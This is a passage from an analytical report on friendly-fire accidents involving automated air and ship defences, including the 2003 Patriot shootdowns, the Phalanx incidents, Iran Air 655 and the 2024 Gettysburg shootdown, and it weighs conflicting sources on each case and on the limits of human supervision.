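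The flight route planners had not accounted for the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire. The Tornado followed the published speed and height for its return. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew unaware of the failure would not know to use it. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

The two governments stressed different parts of this chain. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Five of the RAF board's eight factors concerned Patriot. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The evidence supports both emphases. The board concluded that a working encrypted reply would have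 prevented the shot, but transponders do fail, and McCarthy's main criticism is that the battery depended on this one source of identification.

### The F-16

After the loss of the Tornado, a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, announced that the Americans had reviewed their rules and that his crews were in no danger of an accidental engagement. Within a day or so, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. Its pilot fired on the battery and disabled it, but nobody was hurt, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

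This is the least documented of the three events. The Defense Science Board has one sentence on it, which says the aircraft fired on a Patriot battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* adds that the crew had left the system to operate automatically while they took cover, and that the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. UPI, relying on a newspaper report, says the crew was sheltering from incoming artillery.

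If these press accounts are right, a system designed for human supervision was running with nobody at the controls. The pilot ended the encounter by shooting, although he too had mistaken a friend for an enemy. Neither UPI nor Government Executive explains why the battery, if it was in automatic mode, had not already fired.

### The F-18

On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F-18 back towards the carrier *Kitty Hawk* with another F-18 from his squadron. Near Karbala, in central Iraq, two Patriot PAC-3 missiles hit his aircraft and killed him. CBS News reported that early accounts conflicted over whether friendly or Iraqi fire had hit the jet.

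In Hawley's account, a precaution introduced after the loss of the Tornado contributed to the accident on 2 April. Commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before anyone fired. A battery in automatic mode could still track and classify objects, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. That day, the system reported a false missile track, which Hawley attributes to radar interference.

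The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired at the false track without further approval. The interceptor's seeker then found White's aircraft.

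The order to bring the launcher to ready was dangerous because its effect depended on the operating mode. In automatic mode, it removed the last obstacle to firing. The standby rule required a human decision before the system could fire, but the officer who gave the order did not realize he was making that decision.

Central Command described a different error. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), its summary said that a battery mistook the F-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

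The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference or software flaw could have misled both.

The remedy depends on whether the missile track was a mislabelled jet, which better classification could help prevent, or a phantom, which would require a fix to the radar or to the way the system combines signals. In 2007 Hawley described the F-18 as misclassified, but in 2017 he described a false track. Theodore Postol, a missile specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offered an explanation that could reconcile the two accounts. He told MIT Technology Review that nearby Patriot radars might have picked up one another's signals, created false targets and associated them with real aircraft. He also believed that the interceptors had changed course significantly to reach the jets, which would fit a track that did not match the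 aircraft's actual path.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of the crews. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown and reconstructed that night from unnamed Army sources. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. The crew could have pressed one control to check whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone saw the data.

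About 100 miles further south, another battery's screen showed the second F-18 first as an unknown aircraft and then as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than the first crew and held fire to examine the flight data. The second pilot survived. The case shows that operators could catch the error, but that doing so depended heavily on having time to check.

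Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not accurately reconstruct the events. Without recorder data, none of the three accounts can settle the disagreement between Hawley and Central Command.

### Warnings before the shootdowns

False missile tracks had troubled the battalion for weeks before the invasion. At its headquarters in Kuwait, Riggs saw a contractor's employee burst in, shouting at the crew not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. They tried to learn to tell false tracks from real ones, but the contractor's trainer could not reproduce the fault for practice. An internal Army report later stated that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war and that nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

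Friendly fire in shared airspace was a known problem long before 2003. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found the level of simulated friendly fire unacceptably high in an August 1993 military test that put friendly aircraft and missile batteries in the same airspace. In a simulation study presented in 1995, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds while in range of a Patriot, whereas hostile aircraft did so for at least 90 seconds. According to UPI, the study found that waiting 60 seconds before firing would reduce the likelihood of friendly fire by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through.

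That rule would have been hard to apply to the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had about a minute and their screen showed a missile coming towards them. A delay that is safe against a slow aircraft may be fatal against a missile, so the rule works only if the system has already told the two apart correctly.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. The coalition had deployed up to 40 US fire units and 22 from four other countries. These units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Its task force counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

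The task force found that the friendly-fire incidents involved complex chains of failures, and it often had too little data to establish exact causes. It found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships could not combine their tracks into one picture, so a battery could be "very much alone".

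The task force also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. In 30 days, the batteries had nine missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. The task force wanted operators to have more control, and it recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. McCarthy argues that friendly aircraft will inevitably come within range of missile batteries if both are to do their jobs. Corridors can reduce those encounters or make them easier to interpret, but can't eliminate them.

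### Two wrong shots in eleven, or in millions

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in Iraq, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore gives a friendly-fire rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board, by contrast, stressed the millions of occasions on which a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. The same two shootdowns produce very different rates, depending on what one divides them by:

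| Divide the two shootdowns by | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% | The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft |
| 41,000 flights | 1 in 20,500 | The risk to a coalition aircraft on each flight |
| About 2.5 million possible observations | About 1 in 1.2 million | The risk each time a battery observed a friendly aircraft |

The first figure is high because there were so few real targets. Suppose there are *N* friendly observations, each with a chance *p* of leading to a wrong shot, and the batteries correctly engage *H* hostile missiles. The expected share of wrong shots is then roughly *Np* / (*Np* + *H*). In Iraq *Np* was about 2 and *H* was 9, which gives 2/11, or about 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas and the batteries had engaged them all, the share would have fallen to 0.2%, even though Patriot would have been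 no better at recognising friendly aircraft. With only nine missiles to engage, Patriot would have needed an error rate per observation about 22 times lower to reduce the share to 1%.

Pilots need to know the risk per flight, but an officer deciding whether to approve a shot needs to know how likely the target is to be a missile. A system that almost always identifies aircraft correctly can still be wrong in many of its firing decisions. False tracks make the officer's problem worse. Riggs writes of "hundreds" of them during the deployment. If he is right, they outnumbered the nine real targets by more than ten to one, and crews must have rejected nearly all of them.

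None of these rates is precise. If the 11 engagements were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong shots would run from about 2% to 52%. The rate per observation also depends on a rough estimate of exposure. All three rates omit near misses, so they don't count the F-16 and the second F-18 as failures, although Patriot misidentified both.

### Hawley's warning

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. He had long doubted that Safeguard's firing logic suited Patriot. In 1992, while working on an air defence project at Fort Bliss, he urged the people who developed Patriot's equipment and training to be cautious with the automatic mode, but he writes that he "got nowhere". He argued in an unpublished paper that automation would change the operator's job from controlling the system to watching it, which people do badly.

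After the Gulf War, the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training, according to Hawley. The automatic mode still gave operators few chances to intervene. The launcher standby rule of 2003 was an attempt to add one during the Iraq War, without redesigning the system or retraining the crews.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked how soldiers could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When Hawley gave his old paper to the Army's investigators, one of their technical specialists told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

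The evidence that Hawley foresaw the problems comes mainly from his own account, but a document from the time supports it. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) reported work he had begun in October 1992. He warned that operators of automated systems could lose track of the situation and lose the skills they needed to intervene, and that the consequences would be most apparent in critical events. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) published a version of the 1992 paper in *The Human Side of Automation*, but it is weaker evidence of what he knew beforehand because it discusses the shootdowns in Iraq. Hawley says his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than their number or timing.

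### Operators, software or the organisation

Central Command said in its summary of the F-18 inquiry that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this judgement hindsight. White was killed six seconds after radioing that he could see two missiles, so the tactical director may have had very little time. Central Command announced that nobody would face discipline. The other battery's decision to hold fire on the second F-18 is the best evidence that a different decision was possible, but its crew was further from the supposed threat.

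Other critics blamed the technology. Coyle, the former head of testing, called software the weak point and doubted that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, fully understood how its computers and software worked. John Pike, who ran the research group GlobalSecurity.org, said the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot radars so close together. A Raytheon spokesman, accurately quoting the Defense Science Board, replied to MIT Technology Review that two of the main weaknesses, identification and awareness of the wider situation, were not limited to Patriot. But the board had also criticised Patriot's displays and software.

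Hawley attributes the shootdowns to organisational failures. In his account, designers automated Patriot's functions without working out which tasks would be left to the operators or whether people could do them. Operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified objects, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and neither training nor battle procedures covered it. The Army trained crews in routine drills and put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

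The remedies these explanations suggest would have helped in different cases. A fix for radar interference might have saved White but not the Tornado crew, because the Tornado's track was real. Narrower criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile would have helped only the Tornado. Training Patriot crews to question false alarms might have helped in both cases. A better link to headquarters might have helped the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, and a shared warning about false tracks might have helped the one that fired on the F-18.

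That makes the organisational explanation the broadest of the three. Testers had also seen Patriot misclassify objects before the war, which fits Ding's account of faults that someone already knew about. The fatal combination of standby launchers and automatic mode looks more like one of Perrow's normal accidents. Because the organisational explanation covers design, testing, training and staffing, it can fit almost any failure, and it doesn't show which change would have prevented the most harm. Hawley's criticism is more credible because it includes his own profession, which had assessed Patriot for some 20 years without pressing the warning.

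### Where the accounts differ

Sources give different dates for the Tornado partly because of time zones. The Ministry of Defence gives 2348 on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, and Flight International (2004) uses 23 March. UPI and Government Executive say 24 March, which appears to be an error. UPI places the F-16 event one day after the Tornado, so its implied date of 25 March may also be a day late. Most accounts date the F-18's loss to 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974*, a user-editable entry, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April, which a time-zone difference could also explain.

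The operating mode matters because it determines who made the decision to fire. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Tornado accident says that the Patriot crew launched the missile after considering whether to engage, which suggests that a person approved the shot. Hawley and colleagues write that Patriots engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that operators monitored, but the system identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so their statement may not cover it. The ministry's summary is better evidence for the Tornado case than general statements about the war. Accounts of the F-18 case conflict. Hawley says that an order to get ready led to a launch because the system was in automatic mode, while Central Command said that the command centre ordered the launch. No public data confirms either account.

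The sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, Hawley says less than ten seconds, and The Cove says three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction. The three-minute figure covers a longer interval because it includes the missile's flight. Hawley may have meant only the last stage of the decision, but he doesn't say so. The one-minute figure is the best supported, because the RAF board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. Flight International calls the Patriot crew "newly trained" and the ministry calls them "fully trained", but both could be true.

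### Iraqi action and the threat of it

No official report or press account of the three events above blames Iraqi jamming or spoofing. Postol theorised that interference from other Patriot radars caused the F-18's false track. The Army's lessons-learned briefing mentioned "jammed" transponders, but according to Government Executive, this meant that too many friendly IFF queries had overloaded them in earlier tests and exercises. The evidence is limited because the full US reports are secret and the F-18 battalion's recorders had failed, but the known faults are enough to explain the shootdowns without any Iraqi deception.

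Iraqi forces influenced the crews' decisions. They were firing ballistic missiles, and according to Riggs, intelligence officers had warned the battalion involved in the F-18 shootdown to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads near Karbala. The F-16 incident has the most direct link to enemy action, if artillery did drive the crew from its controls. Even then, the Iraqis were presumably trying to hit the battery, not to make it target an American jet.

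Green Flag, a 1988 military exercise, gives some idea of what deliberate jamming could have added. It simulated a battle in which jamming blocked both IFF and radio. When friendly fighters strayed into zones reserved for missile defence, Patriot batteries simulated firing on them 50% of the time. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6%, according to UPI's account of a thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major. These percentages are not comparable with the rates from Iraq because the exercise counted simulated shots at aircraft that had strayed. But in Iraq one silent transponder contributed to the loss of the Tornado, and an opponent who could jam IFF would silence many aircraft at once.

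## Accident reports: ship and gun defences, 1988 to 2024

All three Patriot incidents happened during an invasion, so it is hard to separate the system's faults from the strain of expecting an attack. Accidents with the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system and a South African anti-aircraft gun allow a comparison, since three happened in training exercises with no enemy nearby and three in combat zones.

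### Three accidents in training

On Wednesday 11 October 1989, during a routine gunnery exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia, fire from the Phalanx gun on the US amphibious cargo ship *El Paso* hit the assault ship *Iwo Jima*. It killed the navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor. Many later accounts give the date as 10 October, but the Navy said that week that it happened on the Wednesday.

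The Navy did not explain at first what the gun had been aiming at. According to a version repeated in later accounts, the Phalanx had already hit a target drone and fired at it again as it fell towards the sea, with the *Iwo Jima* in the line of fire. If that is right, the radar was tracking a real object, and the gun kept treating the wreckage as a threat.

In June 1996 a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft towed a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* during the Rim of the Pacific exercise. The destroyer's crew were supposed to identify the jet, then find and fire at the target behind it with their Phalanx gun. The gun locked on to the jet instead. Both aviators ejected, and the *Yugiri* rescued them.

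Japanese officials first suspected a mechanical failure. They said the gun's programming was supposed to prevent it from shooting down the plane (The Virginian-Pilot, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, 1996). Four months later, investigators from Japan's Defense Agency found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996).

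Officials disagreed about the length of the tow cable, which affects how much time the gunnery officer had. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 metres long. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have passed any given point about 23 seconds after the jet in the first case and about half a second after it in the second. A gap of 23 seconds would have given the crew time to let the jet go by, which fits the finding of human error. If the cable was only 100 metres long, the exercise would have been dangerous whatever the officer did, because the gun fired 50 rounds a second.

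The published dates differ only because of the International Date Line. The Virginian-Pilot gives the time in Hawaii, 7.15 p.m. on 3 June, and The War Zone gives the same moment in local time at the scene, 4.15 p.m. on 4 June.

The third training accident was at Lohatla, an army training centre in South Africa's Northern Cape. On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns, lined up 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept shooting. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) wrongly dates the accident to 10 October, which was a Wednesday; the accident happened on a Friday.

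In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, told parliament that the crews had set the guns to manual. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries that the crew has set in advance. The computer was therefore not supposed to be steering the gun. This counts against early reports that suspected the computer, and against a blog post, MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*, that treated the gun as a robot that had gone out of control.

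The army's board of inquiry blamed a broken link between the "hand-motor" selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways, according to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008). The lever's name suggests that it switched between hand and motor drive, so a break there could explain why a gun set to manual turned anyway. The board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. The same pin had failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that a police investigation ruled out both software and negligence.

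A broken pin would explain why the gun turned, but not why nothing stopped it. Richard Young, who ran the defence technology company CCII, told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the crew had not fitted the end-stops, blocks that keep a gun within its arc and would also have cut its power. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition MP, raised a similar question about the pins that limit the gun's field of fire. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the board had completed its report, but the army had not published it, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

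The evidence supports the mechanical explanation much more strongly than the software one, because the board found the same damage in other guns. It remains unsettled whether the crew or its officers also omitted a safeguard, and the army had a stake in the answer.

Accounts differ on how long the burst lasted, but in all of them it was too short for anyone to intervene. Lekota's written statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, and Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that Lekota told parliament it lasted an eighth of a second. That can't be right, because even 15 shots in that time would require one barrel to fire 7,200 rounds a minute, and a Phalanx fires no more than 4,500.

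### The *Missouri* and the chaff

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the US battleship *Missouri* was bombarding Iraqi positions in Kuwait, protected by several ships including the US frigate *Jarrett*. The *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that gives an incoming missile's radar a false target to follow. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun, which the crew had set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit the battleship.

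Accounts differ on what prompted the *Missouri* to launch the chaff. Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the ships shortly before 5 a.m. One fell into the sea, and the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down the other. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* places the Phalanx accident during this attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it that afternoon, after the *Gloucester* had left. In this account, the crew of another British destroyer, the *Exeter*, saw smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well Iraqi troops had blown up.

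There was probably only one accident, because the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* lists a single Gulf War case involving a Phalanx. The War Zone's version seems more likely than the wiki's because it separates the morning attack from the afternoon alarm and explains how each began, while the wiki merges the chaff and the Silkworm into one event. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* describes the morning attack and does not mention any fire from the *Jarrett*, but its account is very short.

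If The War Zone is right, no missile was in the air when the *Jarrett*'s gun fired. The Iraqi attack that morning still contributed to the accident, because it had given the crews good reason to believe the warning.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Airbus airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. This was an unintended engagement, not friendly fire. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that both airlines and the military used.

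The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft correctly. Its magnetic tapes of the radar data showed a steady climb, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Data from a second US warship, the *Sides*, agreed with the tapes. The airliner's transponder was continuously sending the same code in an unencrypted IFF mode.

The crew concluded that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, perhaps to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which hit the airliner nine miles away.

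The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside the normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet inside the corridor, at between 400 and 475 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two accounts.

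Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. This put the burden of proof on the airliner, whose crew did not know that anyone on the ship doubted it. The burden fell similarly on the Tornado that the Patriot crew fired on, since a missing IFF reply counted against the aircraft. But the Airbus was replying, and the *Vincennes* had data that contradicted its crew's conclusion.

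The inquiry blamed the operators' errors on stress, not on Aegis, and the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, also told the head of US Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, according to his memorandum approving the inquiry's report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988). The report's evidence that the recorded data were right is strong because the tapes did not depend on anyone's memory.

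The tapes are weaker evidence that the design was not at fault, because they show what the computers recorded but not how easily a frightened operator could read it on a screen. The investigation was unlikely to pursue that question, since, as Ding pointed out, it never mentioned the company that developed the system.

Iranian gunboats put the crew under pressure, but Iran did not deceive the ship's sensors. A person gave the order to fire, so automatic firing was not the cause.

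### The *Gettysburg* fires on its own aircraft

Thirty-six years later, in the early hours of 22 December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. The ship shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Some accounts give the date as 21 December, using Greenwich time. The Navy released its 152-page investigation report in December 2025 but blacked out many of the conclusions. The most complete account is Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

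The ships were there because the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking shipping and warships. They had tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On the evening of the accident, the *Truman*'s aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew had expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the *Gettysburg*, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he had called his superiors about it.

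Hodges's ship directed air defence for the strike group but had not taken part in planning the mission, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The plan for the carrier's aircraft to defend the group had not been fully approved and had not reached every unit.

### What the crew could and could not see

The *Gettysburg* had several ways to recognise a returning jet, but nearly all of them were working badly that night. Its IFF equipment had failed intermittently for weeks. Sometimes it displayed old replies, did not show encrypted Mode 5 replies, or did not match replies to the ships' shared radar picture. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to exchange positions, had also become less reliable, and it went down for about three hours that evening.

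An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that watches the sky for the strike group, was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser's crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the shots.

The IFF and Link 16 problems were already familiar, while the Hawkeye's fault and the helicopter's landing look like bad luck. Because IFF and Link 16 were often out of order, one more problem could leave the crew without reliable information.

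The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift changed while the jets were returning, and that the incoming operators had not heard about the IFF fault. They believed the strike group had already recovered all its aircraft. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for enemy anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

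A broken IFF is more dangerous when the crew thinks it is working, because operators will then count a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. The investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were functioning. The direction of flight probably made the mistake easier, since a jet returning to a carrier flies towards the ships, as an anti-ship missile does.

### Two missiles and a third target

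Between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. Greenwich time, the *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles. The crew of the first Super Hornet saw one leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When the missile changed course towards them, they ejected. The pilot later wrote that, just after his parachute opened, he heard what he took to be the missile exploding.

The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. They accelerated and prepared to eject, but when the pilot saw the missile's motor burn out, he decided to wait a moment. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators later found this crew, too, would have been justified in ejecting. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it. Air Force Times gives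 no reason.

Signs of the mistake appeared almost at once. At 11.25 the strike group's legal officer noticed symbols for friendly aircraft on an object the system had labelled a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, so some people may have tried to stop the firing without the authority or the means to do so.

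A cease-fire within five minutes would have been much too late to prevent the second shot. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, and the second was heading for its target before the first crew had reached the water. The people who could have prevented it had perhaps a few tens of seconds to realise what the first explosion meant. The five-minute delay was more dangerous for the third aircraft and any others still returning.

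### What the Navy found

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: the *Gettysburg* and the strike group had trained together too little, the cruiser's crew did not challenge their captain forcefully enough, and the group lacked cohesion.

The figures support the first of these. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group, and had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days before it. A strike group official told the investigators that he would have liked a joint practice voyage "longer than two days". The crews had no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

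The investigation criticised Hodges most, concluding that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. It acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his choices, and that his team could not help him regain a clear picture of the situation. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's poor equipment and limited proficiency.

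Fatigue may have contributed to the *Gettysburg*'s error, which came during a night of air strikes and missile attacks, but it is not among the published findings. Fleet Forces Command does not list it as a factor, and Air Force Times mentions only distractions among the people on watch. Breaking Defense refers to regular sleep deprivation, but that finding concerns two destroyers that collided with other ships in 2017.

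### How far automation mattered

A person decided to fire both missiles. In that sense, the *Gettysburg* was under closer human control than the *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, but that did not prevent the mistake. Automation contributed earlier, by producing the tactical picture Hodges relied on. Breaking Defense reports that the investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for trusting the ship's technology too much.

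Navy officers who briefed reporters also blamed the software. One said the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers like the *Gettysburg*, and that sustained combat had exposed faults in Aegis code. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct such faults. It had also started 15 training initiatives.

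If the fault existed across the fleet, other crews were exposed to the same error, and the *Gettysburg* was where it first led to the loss of an aircraft. This affects how the findings about the captain should be read. Yet other ships fought for months without shooting down a friendly jet, and the Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly. A working IFF would probably have prevented the accident, and a crew that knew the IFF was unreliable might have prevented it too. The Navy has an interest in describing the software as repaired. It also had an interest in blaming one captain, but its officers did not put all the blame on the captain.

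A fault in a ship's own IFF is more dangerous than a failed transponder on one aircraft. The Tornado's transponder failure left only that aircraft without proof of identity, but if a ship cannot receive or display replies properly, every friendly aircraft around it can lose that proof at once. That fits the Red Sea incident, where the crew targeted three jets in quick succession.

It's hard to say whether automatic firing would have made things worse. With the same wrong tactical picture, an automatic mode might have fired at all three jets, or it might have rejected them as too slow to be missiles. That depends on classification criteria that the Navy does not publish.

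The Houthis had launched drones and missiles that night, so the crew had reason to expect more. No published account attributes the failures of IFF or Link 16 to Houthi jamming or spoofing. On the day of the accident, Central Command said it "was not the result of hostile fire", according to Janes.

### Sorting the cases

The six accidents had different immediate causes:

| Case | What went wrong first | What led to the shot | Enemy activity |
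|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Operators misread correct data | Captain's order | Gunboats attacking |
| *El Paso*, 1989 | Probably the wrong object: a falling drone | Unclear | None |
| *Missouri* and *Jarrett*, 1991 | Friendly chaff deceived a sensor | Automatic mode | Missile attack or false alarm |
| *Yugiri*, 1996 | Gun tracked the wrong object | Gunnery officer's order | None |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Mechanical fault | Crew resumed firing after a repair | None |
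| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Identification data missing, then a misjudgement | Captain's order | Drones and missiles |

The *Gettysburg* case fits these categories least well, because its crew misread the situation, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, but had much worse data. The *Yugiri* case is also hard to classify, since the gun tracked the wrong object only because an officer had allowed it to fire too early.

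In three of the six cases, an officer ordered the shot that hit the wrong target. Approval by a person fails when the officer and the machine rely on the same faulty picture, as on the *Gettysburg*, or when the officer misunderstands a correct one, as on the *Vincennes*. These cases don't show that approval is useless, because nobody has counted the wrong shots that officers refused to approve.

No opponent deceived a sensor in any of the six incidents. In the three combat cases, the enemy contributed by making crews expect an attack and leaving them less time. But accident reports of this kind are a poor place to look for successful deception, because they record shots at the wrong target, whereas an opponent who fools a defence usually wants it not to fire at all or to waste its missiles on nothing. Records would show such a success as a damaged ship or an empty magazine, and the defending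 side would have good reason to keep the details secret.

The *Missouri* incident is the only case in which a decoy deceived a sensor, and both were American. The accounts don't explain why the gun's computer treated the chaff as a threat. Chaff drifts, while Military Wiki gives the speed of that morning's Silkworm as 605 knots, so the computer should have been able to tell them apart by speed alone. The gun may have picked up the chaff just after launch, while the chaff was still moving quickly.

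The chaff launcher and the gun both seem to have worked as designed, and both ships were trying to protect the *Missouri*. Testing each system separately would probably have found nothing wrong. The accident could happen only if the chaff drifted between the two ships while the frigate's gun was in automatic mode, so it is a clear example of an emergent failure. The US Navy could have found the problem by testing its chaff against its guns.

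## Studies of the people who supervise: experiments and comparison cases

Automated defences have human supervisors partly to catch the machine's errors. Accident reports can't show how often supervisors succeed, because errors caught in time rarely lead to an inquiry. Researchers can measure this in experiments by choosing when the machine will be wrong and counting how many people notice.

### Watching for rare faults

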